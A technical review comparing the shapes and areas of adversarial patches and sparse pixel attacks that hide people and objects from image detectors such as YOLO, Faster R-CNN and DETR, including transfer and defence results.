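The areas here are shares of the image. The paper lists a patch 160 pixels wide as 14.79%, which implies images of 416 × 416 pixels. At that size, the median patch was 120 pixels wide on YOLOv5 and the transformer detector YOLOS, but only 40 on Faster R-CNN.

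| Detector | Success of growing patch | Median area of growing patch | Success at fixed 80 pixels | Success at fixed 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.32% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

Growing the patch worked better than starting with the largest size, probably because the small patch gave the search a better start. A 160-pixel patch can in principle do whatever a smaller patch inside it can, by reproducing the original image everywhere else. But it has 76,800 colour values to set, compared with 4,800 for a 40-pixel patch, and random variations are a poor way to find out how to improve so many values.

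Faster R-CNN was the easiest target here, although it is a two-stage detector and Zhu and colleagues needed larger patches for those. This result calls for some caution because the paper's column for the drop in confidence lists 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, but each success requires a drop of at least 0.25. With a success rate of 89.7%, neither the mean nor the median drop could be that low, so either the column contains something else or the success rule was different.

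To combine the two costs, MohajerAnsari and colleagues multiply the median number of queries by the median share of the image:

J = q_med × a_med

One of the paper's tables gives J as 4.08 for YOLOv5, 0.074 for Faster R-CNN and 24.09 for YOLOS, using median query counts of 49, 8 and 290. The main table, however, gives 1,079 queries for the same attack on YOLOv5 and 177 on Faster R-CNN. The two sets of counts would be consistent if the smaller numbers are iteration counts, with 22 queries per iteration and one additional query for the original image (49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 and 8 × 22 + 1 = 177).

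With the larger counts, J is about 90 for YOLOv5 and 1.6 for Faster R-CNN. J is also lower for Faster R-CNN with the smaller counts. The figure for YOLOS is 290 in both tables and may also be a number of iterations, so its J can't safely be compared with the others.

The attacker can also reduce the number of queries by enlarging the patch sooner, though the final patch may be larger. On YOLOv5, this cut the median from 1,079 queries to 529 without changing the median area or lowering the success rate. On Faster R-CNN, it cut the median only from 177 to 155 and more than doubled the area, from 0.92% to 2.08% of the image. Evidently, many of the smaller patches there would have worked with a little more time.

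### How close the searches come to the minimum

Except for the tiniest perturbations, there are too many possible masks to check whether a smaller change exists. Researchers can therefore only compare searches with one another, and most of these comparisons involve classifiers.

New methods have repeatedly reduced the number of pixels an attack must change. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports an average of 2.62 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, fewer than any of five earlier methods, including Carlini and Wagner's. The best search for one network may not be the best for another, however. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the pixel count with a smooth approximation that gradients could reduce directly. Their attack needed an average of 98 pixels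 to fool ResNet152, a convolutional classifier, while PGD₀ needed 393. On a small vision transformer, PGD₀ needed fewer pixels than the new attack, 170 compared with 211.

Heshmati and colleagues also made a grouped version, which penalises the number of overlapping 16 × 16 windows that contain a changed pixel. It needed 666 pixels on ResNet152 and 860 on the transformer, about seven and four times as many as their scattered version. This increase is larger than in RPAttack, where the limit of ten regions nearly doubled the area. Part of the increase from grouping comes from the choice of search, because the grouped version minimises the number of windows rather than pixels, and another grouped attack fooled the transformer on every image with an average of only 374 pixels.

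*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a paper from November 2026, tests several searches on the same classifiers with the same pixel limit. For nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist other kinds of attack, the limit was 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. PGD₀ left between 15% and 30% of all test images correctly classified. The paper's new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, left between 3% and 12%. A researcher using only PGD₀ would have concluded that many of the images needed more than 20 changed pixels, when 20 were enough.

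The new search doesn't always find the fewest pixels either. The paper compares it with an ensemble from *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which runs two versions of a gradient attack and the random search of *Sparse-RS*, and counts an image as fooled if any of the three succeeds. On one ImageNet transformer with a limit of 50 pixels, the new search failed on 26.4% of the images and the ensemble on 28.4%, but both failed on only 23.4%. This means the ensemble found a solution that the new search had missed for 30 of the 1,000 test images.

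The paper traces much of the difficulty to the size of the changes. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the classifier's margin at pixel i, v the change to its colour, and Δm the true change in the margin, which is the lead of the correct label over the next best. Then

|Δm − gᵢ · v| ≤ λᵢ · C / 2

where C is the number of colour channels and λᵢ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. A sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white, so the error can be larger than the predicted effect. On two of the ImageNet classifiers, the candidates in the top 0.1% of the gradient ranking should have reduced the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Adding them actually increased it by 0.02 to 0.05.

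Gradients predicted the effect of removing a changed pixel much better than the effect of adding a new one. On four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removal and 0.06 to 0.12 for addition, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a useless one. The prediction for removal multiplies the gradient by the pixel's current change, as Carlini and Wagner did a decade earlier. The higher correlation for removal supports their approach of starting with many changed pixels and removing the weakest, at least on classifiers.

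At each step, Gradient-guided Random Search swaps some of its changed pixels for new ones. It follows the gradient closely when choosing which pixels to drop, but only loosely when choosing which to add. It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient indicates, then runs the classifier on the result. It keeps the swap only if the loss has improved, and otherwise tries other pixels.

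Checking each swap before accepting it mattered more than any other part of the design. When the attack accepted every swap, the share of images that survived rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. A simplified model in the paper helps explain why. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels needs at least 10 helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient gives no information and the attack accepts every new set of pixels, each set has at most about one chance in 70 million of succeeding. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps.

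RPAttack and the movable rectangles both change their masks without such a check. An attack on a detector has to overcome more than one label, but it could still apply the same rule by running the detector after each mask change and undoing the change if the boxes' scores haven't fallen. Considerably smaller areas than those two searches found may therefore be enough to hide an object.

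## Shapes compared at an equal share of the object's area

The contest entries and the pixel searches differed in more than their masks, so comparing them can't show how much the shape itself matters. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They compared squares, grids and scattered pixels with their own attack, Adversarial Semantic Contour, which repaints thin lines along an object's outline. Their 2021 workshop paper covers four detectors, and the full paper, published in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2023, covers nine.

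### The experiment

For the full paper, Zhang and colleagues picked 1,000 COCO photographs of people at random and another 1,000 of other kinds of object. They added 1,000 people and vehicles from each of two collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. The nine detectors were:

- three one-stage detectors: SSD512, YOLOv3 and YOLOX
- three two-stage detectors: Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer as its feature extractor
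- three transformer detectors: DETR, DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR

The outline could cover at most 5% of the object on COCO and 10% on the street scenes, and the rival patterns got the same area. The results are successful detection rates (SDR), the share of attacked objects that the detector still finds, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the rate for people ranged from 92.1% on YOLOv3 to 99.6% on DETR, so a few of the people counted as hidden are ones the detector would have missed anyway.

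Six of the nine masks stay fixed while the attacker optimises the colours: one square, four smaller squares, a small grid, a grid of two lines in each direction (the 2×2 grid), strips down the middle of each body part, and the outline. The square follows Thys and colleagues, and the grids follow the contest entry of Wu and colleagues.

Each of the other three masks comes from a search. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack removes the least useful pixels round by round, and PGD₀ keeps the pixels whose colours have changed most. Both can pick pixels anywhere in the image. The third search starts from the outline and changes it.

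### Drawing the outline and resampling it

For the COCO photographs of people, Zhang and colleagues used a segmentation network to label each pixel by body part. They then eroded these regions, stripping off their outermost pixels, to get thin, connected lines. The lines follow the person's silhouette and also run between the head and torso and between the torso and arms. For all other objects, the researchers used the silhouettes supplied with the dataset, so those outlines only separate the object from its background.

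In the method as they first state it, the outline can then move. Let θ be the numbers that describe its position, θ₀ their starting values and β a constant between 0 and 1. Each update is

θ ← (1 − β)θ + β(∇θ log p(ȳ | θ, t) + θ₀)

where p(ȳ | θ, t) is the probability that the detector assigns to "background" for the object. The θ₀ term pulls the outline back to where it started, and the gradient pushes it away. Suppose a point on the outline started at column 50 and has moved to column 60, the gradient is 4 and β is 0.1. The update moves the point to 59.4. If the gradient stayed at 4, the point would settle at column 54.

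In practice, Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with random sampling. They drew new pixels near the outline and optimised the colours again. Their workshop paper describes this as a loop in which they evaluated each new set of pixels before deciding whether to adopt it.

The sampling was run only on objects that the fixed outline had failed to hide. It breaks the lines into dots scattered around the outline, so the "optimised outline" is a sparse perturbation. The comparison therefore includes Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD₀ as well as the connected patterns.

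### Results for people

The table gives the percentage of people whom five of the detectors still found.

| Mask | SSD512 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| One square | 6.2 | 11.5 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 94.5 |
| Four squares | 22.8 | 17.0 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.4 |
| Small grid | 2.0 | 0.4 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 85.7 |
| 2×2 grid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 75.3 |
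| Strips | 1.1 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 21.4 | 47.9 |
| Fixed outline | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 25.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 46.6 |
| PGD₀ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 21.8 |
| Optimised outline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

On Faster R-CNN, the square and the optimised outline differ by 83 points. Spreading the same number of pixels over a 2×2 grid, not fitted to the person's shape, closes 57 of those points, or about two thirds of the gap. Lines that follow the body close more of it, and the fixed outline closes nine tenths. The pattern on Mask R-CNN is almost the same.

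On DETR, by contrast, the grid closes only about a fifth of the gap, while the strips close half and the fixed outline closes more than three quarters. The grid and the strips both consist of thin lines with the same total area, so the position of the lines matters much more on this detector.

The one-stage detectors in the table are so easy to fool that the choice among thin patterns hardly matters. The 2×2 grid hid all but 9 of the 1,000 people from SSD512 and all but 2 from YOLOv3, slightly better than the fixed outline, which failed to hide 7 from YOLOv3. Even the square hid around nine people in ten. Results differed a little more on YOLOX, a newer one-stage detector, which found 25.2% of people behind the square, 5.3% behind the grid and 1.7% behind the fixed outline.

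The fixed outline, which involves no search for pixels, did about as well as PGD₀ on Faster R-CNN, with 9.7% against 8.8%. Resampling then improved the outline's results a great deal. The text of the full paper gives the improvement for people on DETR as 10.1 points, but this must be a mistake, because the rates in its table, 25.3% and 5.2%, are 20.1 points apart.

The Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer was the most robust to the optimised outline and still detected 10.7% of people. DAB-DETR detected 1.0% and Deformable DETR 0.3%. Both used the lower confidence threshold of 0.3, which makes objects harder to hide, so the threshold can't explain why they did so much worse than DETR.

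### Other objects and street scenes

The ranking is less tidy beyond the photographs of people, as these detection rates on Faster R-CNN and DETR show.

| Mask | Faster R-CNN, other COCO objects | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | DETR, other COCO objects | DETR, Cityscapes | DETR, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 57.3 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| 2×2 grid | 12.1 | 22.9 | 17.5 | 45.0 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
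| Strips | 25.7 | 30.4 | 24.1 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| Fixed outline | 9.4 | 21.4 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 22.4 | 29.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| PGD₀ | 5.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 43.7 |
| Optimised outline | 3.8 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 8.0 |

For people on COCO, the fixed outline beat the 2×2 grid by 18.6 points against Faster R-CNN. On the other three sets, it led by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Against Mask R-CNN, its lead was 22.1 points for people on COCO and 1.1 to 3.8 points on the other sets.

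Zhang and colleagues say that part segmentation gives a more precise outline, which carries more information about the object. A simpler possibility is that, on two-stage detectors, much of the outline's advantage over the grid comes from lines inside the body rather than from the boundary between object and background. The outlines of the COCO people include the boundaries between body parts, so some lines cross the middle of the body, which the other outlines leave untouched. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the sets also differ in the kinds of object and, for the street scenes, in the area limit. Testing the same people with and without the inner lines would settle it.

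On DETR, the fixed outline beat the grid by 26 to 49 points on all three sets, even though these outlines have no inner lines. This is the paper's best evidence that the outline itself matters, at least for DETR.

In the street scenes, how the fixed outline compared with the searches depended on the detector. On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN detected 4.7% of objects under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 21.4% with the fixed outline. DETR detected 36.7% under the attack and 22.4% with the outline. The fixed outline hid more objects than every other fixed pattern across all nine detectors and both sets of street scenes, but sometimes only slightly more. On BDD100K, the Swin version of Mask R-CNN detected 51.1% of objects with the outline and 51.4% with the grid.

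On the one-stage detectors, a grid sometimes did better than the outline. With COCO objects other than people, the 2×2 grid left 1.0% detected on YOLOv3 and 2.8% on SSD512, while the fixed outline left 2.9% and 3.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack also beat the optimised outline on these objects, leaving 0.4% detected on YOLOv3 and 1.0% on SSD512, compared with 1.0% and 1.8% for the outline.

### Other goals, and speed

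Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on people with two other goals. In the first, they tried to lower the detector's confidence in the correct label, and counted a person as detected only if the label was still correct. Faster R-CNN detected 82.0% of people with the square, 24.7% with the grid, 7.4% with the fixed outline and 1.2% with the optimised outline. These figures are close to the hiding results, as expected, because a hidden person also has no correct label.

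In the second, they tried to push the box away from the person. They measured its position with "complete IoU", a version of IoU that also penalises boxes with the wrong centre or proportions. The average on Faster R-CNN fell from 0.87 without an attack to 0.70 with the square, 0.27 with the grid, 0.10 with the fixed outline and 0.05 with the optimised one. But they counted a missing box as 0, so an attack that hides people gets a low score without moving any boxes. They say the optimised outline did best on all nine detectors, but in their table PGD₀ did slightly better on YOLOv3, at 0.0067 against 0.0078.

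The loss also converged fastest for the outline on eight of the nine detectors, all but YOLOv3, in a test on 100 images where every fixed pattern could hide the object. Because these images were easy, the test doesn't show how the speeds compare on harder ones.

### The same baselines, two years apart

The two papers can be compared directly. Both report results for 1,000 people on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and SSD512, and their detection rates without an attack are identical, which suggests that they used the same photographs and detectors. The workshop paper also includes a tighter limit of 3.5%.

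| Mask | Faster R-CNN, 2021, 3.5% | Faster R-CNN, 2021, 5% | Faster R-CNN, 2023, 5% | SSD512, 2021, 3.5% | SSD512, 2021, 5% | SSD512, 2023, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 86.8 | 70.6 | 85.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Four squares | 78.6 | 55.0 | 76.4 | 34.8 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| Small grid | 54.2 | 33.7 | 46.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2×2 grid | 24.6 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Strips | 38.6 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
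| Fixed outline | 13.4 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Optimised outline | 6.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the 5% limit, each outline has the same score on Faster R-CNN in 2021 and 2023, but the square's score worsened from 70.6% to 85.0% and the 2×2 grid's from 12.7% to 28.3%. The fixed outline's lead over the grid therefore grew from 3.0 to 18.6 points.

A likely cause is a change in the area allowed for competing patterns. Zhang and colleagues gave each one at least as much area as the outline in the workshop paper, but exactly the same area in the full paper. If the outline of a large person covers 3.5% of the silhouette, a square on that person could cover the full 5% under the earlier rule, but only 3.5% under the later one.

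The results for squares fit this explanation well. In 2023 they did about as badly as under the 3.5% limit in 2021 (85.0% and 86.8% for one square, 76.4% and 78.6% for four). The results for the 2×2 grid and the strips fit it less well. The grid did worse in 2023 than at 3.5% in 2021. The strips barely changed, though tightening the limit to 3.5% in 2021 had raised their rate from 15.1% to 38.6%. Perhaps their area was already close to the outline's in 2021. Changes in the optimisation may also have contributed. Neither paper tests the effect of the rule, so this is only the most plausible explanation.

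The ranking of the rival patterns isn't stable. The 2×2 grid beat the strips on Faster R-CNN under both limits in 2021 but lost to them by 11.5 points in 2023. The 2023 rule is fairer for a comparison at equal area, but the 2021 results still suggest that an attacker who can cover a little more area gets most of the outline's benefit from a plain grid, without segmenting the person first.

Shape made little apparent difference on one-stage detectors at the 5% limit, but tightening the limit to 3.5% made compact patterns much less effective. The share of people still detected with the square rose from 2.0% to 15.6% on SSD512, and from 2.6% to 23.8% on YOLOv4, which only the workshop paper tested. Thin patterns held up better. At 3.5%, the grid left only 1.9% of people detected on SSD512, slightly fewer than the fixed outline's 2.2%.

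### One person, nine minimum areas

Zhang and colleagues used a single photograph to look for the smallest area that hides a person from DETR. The square needed 32.67% of the person's area, the four squares 25.11%, the fixed outline 2.94% and the optimised outline 1.78%.

The other results make the tenfold difference seem less specific to outlines. The 2×2 grid needed 4.11%, PGD₀ 4.43% and Carlini and Wagner's attack 3.50%. In this picture, a plain grid needed an eighth of the area that the square did, and the fixed outline reduced that by less than a third.

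The person in the photograph is also unusually easy to hide with a grid. Using up to 5% of the area, the grid hid only a quarter of people from DETR, but here 4.11% was enough. The strips needed 9.88%, more than twice as much, although they hid about twice as many people as the grid in the full test. An average over many people could look quite different.

### Weak points of the design

Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune the other methods. They sped up Carlini and Wagner's attack by removing more pixels per round, which may have made it discard useful ones, and they took PGD₀'s settings from earlier work. Better searches have appeared since, at least for classifiers, so 8.8% on Faster R-CNN isn't necessarily the best that free placement can do.

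The extra search is a more serious problem. The fixed outline failed on 97 people on Faster R-CNN, and resampling then hid 77 of them. The optimised outline's 2.0% therefore reflects at least two attempts on every difficult image, while none of the rival patterns got a second attempt. If an attacker tried the fixed outline first and ran PGD₀ on the failures, only 0.9% of people would remain detected if the two attacks failed independently. If everyone PGD₀ failed to hide was also someone the outline failed to hide, 8.8% would remain. The true figure is probably between the two, since some people are harder to hide than others. Because 2.0% is also in that range, the published figures aren't enough to tell whether resampling around the outline is any better than trying a second method.

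The square was also used differently here than in the work of Thys and colleagues, who designed theirs as a universal patch. The attacker optimised the square's colours separately for each photograph, which helps the attack, but the square could cover at most 5% of the person, about a quarter of the size of an ordinary person-hiding patch. The 85.0% detection rate at that size is therefore very weak evidence of how a printed patch would perform at its usual size.

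A square in a better position might have done better too, though perhaps not by much. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues removed the features that guide the position of their growing patch, the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 77.5% to 78.9% on YOLOv5 and from 89.7% to 89.6% on Faster R-CNN. Their patches could grow much larger than 5% of an object, so position may matter more for smaller patches.

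Chance is a minor issue for the main result. If a detector finds a share p of n people, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With n = 1,000, the standard error on Faster R-CNN is 1.4 points for the grid's rate of 28.3% and 0.9 points for the fixed outline's 9.7%. The gap between these rates is much too large to be due to chance in which photographs were drawn. The 0.9-point difference between the fixed outline and PGD₀ is too small to mean much.

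Every pattern was tested on the same people, so the small differences on one-stage detectors depend on the cases where one pattern works and the other fails. On YOLOv3, the grid failed on 2 people and the outline on 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur between 6% and 18% of the time, depending on how many failures they share. For the other COCO objects, the grid failed on 10 and the outline on 29, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if they were equally good. The grid's advantage over the outline on YOLOv3 is therefore doubtful for people but probably real for other objects.

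### Comparisons by other groups

Later studies are relevant to parts of this ranking, but none described here repeats the experiment with the same masks on the same kinds of detector.

The study closest in design, *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024), tested image classifiers and models that match images to text. It changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels, arranged as scattered dots, a row, a column, a diagonal or a compact patch. It used the same evolutionary search for every arrangement, without access to gradients. Scattered pixels worked best on five of the six models. On the sixth, ALIGN, the compact patch worked best, and 16 pixels (0.019% of the image) were enough to change the answer in 99% of cases.

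Scattered pixels could have formed the same patch, so the result on ALIGN must be due to the search. For 16 scattered pixels, the search has to find 80 numbers, two coordinates and three colour values for each pixel. A patch needs only 50, because one pair of coordinates fixes the position of all 16 pixels. With a limited number of queries, the smaller search can easily do better. The study still supports the finding by Zhang and colleagues that scattered pixels usually beat compact ones at an equal count, although detectors may behave differently and 16 pixels are far fewer than the hundreds that Zhang and colleagues typically had.

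*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) optimises the shape of patches meant to hide pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras. The optimised shapes succeeded in 73.33% of cases on YOLOv3. Circles of the same size in the same places succeeded in 15.00% of cases, and squares in 2.50%. However, those places were chosen to suit the optimised shapes, so squares might have done better elsewhere.

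*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) separates the effects of shape and location. The attack succeeded on 93.60% of pedestrians when both were optimised. It succeeded less often with optimised shapes at random locations or simple shapes at optimised locations, and never when neither was optimised.

Equal area is hard to enforce when an attack optimises the shape itself. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) compares several such attacks on YOLOv3 and notes that they have no setting that strictly fixes the final size. It therefore reports the average share of the bounding box that the final shapes covered, which was 11.67% for its own method. Wang and colleagues used ordinary photographs and compared their optimised white shape with simple shapes of similar area.

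*BadPatch* (2024) reports that, among patches of the same size filled with random noise, squares were more effective than irregular shapes. The colours were not optimised, so the test mostly measures how much a patch disrupts detection by covering part of a person. The experiment of Zhang and colleagues suggests that the order could change with optimised colours.

The most relevant recent test of position is in *Out-of-the-box*, which used the random search of Sparse-RS to attack YOLOv11 with scattered pixels. With a limit of 0.5% of the image, the search removed the detected object in 76.9% of cases when it could place pixels anywhere. A second version could only change pixels in a minimal set that is enough for the detector to report the object when the rest of the image is masked. This restriction reduced the success rate to 64.1%, but the changes were much less noticeable, with an average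 LPIPS of 0.065 instead of 0.241.

In 62% of cases, some of those sufficient pixels lay outside the detector's own box. On YOLO, a small change to the pixels outside the box removed the object in 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for a change to those inside. On average, though, the successful changes outside covered less than a third of the area.

The same paper includes a crude test of boundaries, which adds random noise to a band around the edge of the box. At an LPIPS of at most 0.05, this removed 10% of objects, while noise on the sufficient pixels removed 28% in one version of the attack. This is only weak evidence against attacking the outline, because a rectangular band doesn't follow an object's outline and the test didn't use gradients to optimise the noise. It suggests that the best places to attack vary from image to image, so a fixed rule such as always attacking the edge will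 miss some of them.

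## Unseen detectors and filtered images

In their tests at a 5% object share, Zhang and colleagues had access to the gradients of the detector they were attacking, and the altered image reached it without further changes. In practice, an attacker may not know the detector's weights or how the image will be processed before detection. Either problem could weaken thin patterns more than squares, because thin patterns depend on fine detail.

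An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can query the target many times, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues did with their growing patch. Otherwise, the attacker can optimise the pattern on detectors whose weights are available and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

### Optimising on a group of known detectors

A pattern optimised on one detector may exploit quirks that no other detector shares. Attackers therefore often optimise on several at once, for instance by minimising their average loss:

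L(x′) = (1/K) · Σₖ Lₖ(x′)

Here K is the number of known detectors, and Lₖ is the loss on detector k. If making a pixel lighter would lower the loss by 0.3 on one detector but raise it by 0.2 on each of two others, the average would rise, so the attacker makes the pixel darker instead. When a change lowers the loss on all three detectors, the effects add up, and such changes seem the most likely to work on a fourth.

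Attacks that work on known detectors may not work on unseen ones. In the 2020 contest, Bao's crosses removed only about a tenth of the boxes from the two unidentified detectors. Being free to place pixels anywhere may not help against an unseen detector either, so experiments are needed to find out which shapes transfer best.

### Fifteen unseen detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on 1,000 COCO images. They optimised hiding patterns on an older group of detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and YOLOv3) and separately on a newer group (YOLOX, DETR and Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer). They then tested the altered images on 15 other detectors.

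The patterns changed about 15% of the object's area according to the paper's description of the experiment, but around 10% according to its abstract. The tests with gradients changed 5%. For a person whose silhouette covers 15,000 pixels, that is 2,250 or 1,500 pixels, compared with 750 in the tests with gradients. An outline that is one pixel thick at 5% can be about three pixels thick at 15%.

The table shows the percentage of objects that an ordinary Mask R-CNN still found and the average drop in detection rate, in percentage points, across all 15 targets. The paper gives averages of 22.26 and 12.41 for the outline, and the other averages follow from its results for each detector.

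| Mask | Mask R-CNN, older group | Average drop, older group | Mask R-CNN, newer group | Average drop, newer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7 | – | 95.7 | – |
| One square | 90.1 | 3.8 | 95.0 | 1.9 |
| Four squares | 87.5 | 6.3 | 94.6 | 2.8 |
| Small grid | 80.3 | 11.1 | 92.7 | 5.9 |
| 2×2 grid | 75.4 | 14.6 | 89.9 | 8.7 |
| Strips | 77.4 | 14.6 | 91.3 | 6.9 |
| Fixed outline | 63.7 | 22.3 | 85.7 | 12.4 |

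The ranking is much the same as with gradients, with squares worst, grids and strips in between, and the outline best, but every pattern was far weaker. The best result was on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, where the outline from the older group cut the share of objects found from 90.1% to 52.8%. No pattern hid half of the objects from any of the 15 detectors. With gradients and at most a third of the area, Mask R-CNN had found only 10.8% of people under the same kind of outline.

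Zhang and colleagues write that the outline had the lowest detection rate on all 15 detectors, but their table contains an exception. With patterns from the older group, CornerNet, which locates an object by finding two corners of its box, detected 80.7% of objects with the outline and 77.2% with the strips. With patterns from the newer group, the outline had the lowest rate on CornerNet by only 0.1 percentage points.

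The table covers only fixed masks. It leaves out Carlini and Wagner's attack, PGD₀ and the optimised outline, so it can't show how well scattered pixels transfer. Scattered pixels might lose more of their effect on unseen detectors than a grid does, because a search fits both their positions and their colours to the known detectors.

The older group's patterns transferred better for every shape. One possible reason is that several of the targets, including Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, descend from Faster R-CNN and so resemble it. The newer group also contains a Mask R-CNN, but with a different feature extractor, and its patterns had little effect on the ordinary version. Another possibility is that the newer detectors are harder to fool, so the attacker starts with a weaker pattern.

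### Transfer to transformer detectors

DAB-DETR, one of the 15 targets, still found 79.4% of objects with the older group's outline and 82.3% with the newer group's, even though DETR, its predecessor, is in the newer group. When Zhang and colleagues used DAB-DETR's own gradients, it found only 4.0% of people with an outline of at most 5%. DAB-DETR is therefore much easier to fool when the attacker can use its gradients.

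Later studies found a similar contrast using faint noise over the whole image. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked 12 transformer detectors using their gradients. The hiding version of their attack, AFOG, reduced every detector's mAP from between 42.1% and 62.9% to 5.1% or less. They compare AFOG with five earlier attacks that other researchers had optimised on substitute detectors. Those attacks left a Swin-based detector with an mAP of 42% to 51%, although they were allowed changes twice as large as AFOG's.

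In the February 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues, the most robust target was DINO, a successor to DETR that uses a Swin Transformer to extract features. Only one attack, OSFD, lowered its mAP by more than 5%. The size of the drop depended on where Winter and colleagues had optimised the attack: 15.4% for Faster R-CNN, 27.3% for YOLOv3 and 40.2% for a Mask R-CNN that also uses a Swin Transformer. (Their text gives 27.3% as the limit for OSFD, which overlooks the last figure.)

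They conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but in their tests OSFD lowered the mAP of DETR, a transformer detector, by about 90% whichever detector the attack was developed on. DETR takes its features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so the feature extractor may matter more than the part of the network that outputs the boxes. The age or quality of the model may also matter. YOLOX, a fairly recent convolutional detector, lost at most 12.1% of its mAP to the two mislabelling attacks, CAA and EBAD, though OSFD still lowered it by 70% or more.

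Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested transfer in the other direction. They optimised whole-image noise on four versions of DETR and measured how much of the damage carried over:

transfer rate = drop in accuracy on the target / drop in accuracy on the source

On COCO, the rate was between 56% and 109% among the DETR versions and roughly 50% to 70% from DETR to Faster R-CNN. They call the transfer to Faster R-CNN limited, but on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, it was between 72% and 106%.

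The KITTI transfer rates are somewhat inflated, because the formula compares absolute drops in accuracy and Faster R-CNN started with higher accuracy. In the case with the highest rate, 105.9%, the DETR version fell from 35.2% to 17.6%, losing half its accuracy. That rate implies that Faster R-CNN lost 18.6 points, which is only about a third of its initial 55.3%.

Results for patches are mixed. *Area is all you need*, a 2023 paper on repeated patterns, reports no transfer between detector architectures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches optimised on YOLO detectors also work on Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3.0 to 4.4 points.

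*Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for convolutional detectors can also fool transformer classifiers. It leaves a comparison with random-noise patches to future work, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the image. None of these results shows whether thin patterns still work better than squares on the newest transformer detectors.

### Filters that the attacker knows about

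A defender can also filter the image before passing it to the detector. Zhang and colleagues tried three filters on Faster R-CNN, using the same 1,000 people. Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Bilateral filtering does the same but gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, which preserves sharp edges. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks, describes each as a sum of wave patterns, and stores the finest waves least accurately.

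For the JPEG test, they also trained the detector with compression as part of its input processing. A fourth defence used no filter. They trained Faster R-CNN with a different loss, Probabilistically Compact (PC) Loss, which widens the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the others. These are the percentages of people still found:

| Mask | No defence | Gaussian | Bilateral | JPEG | PC Loss |
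|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| One square | 85.0 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Four squares | 76.4 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| Small grid | 46.9 | 46.3 | 38.6 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| 2×2 grid | 28.3 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Strips | 16.8 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 27.4 | 42.8 |
| Fixed outline | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 28.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
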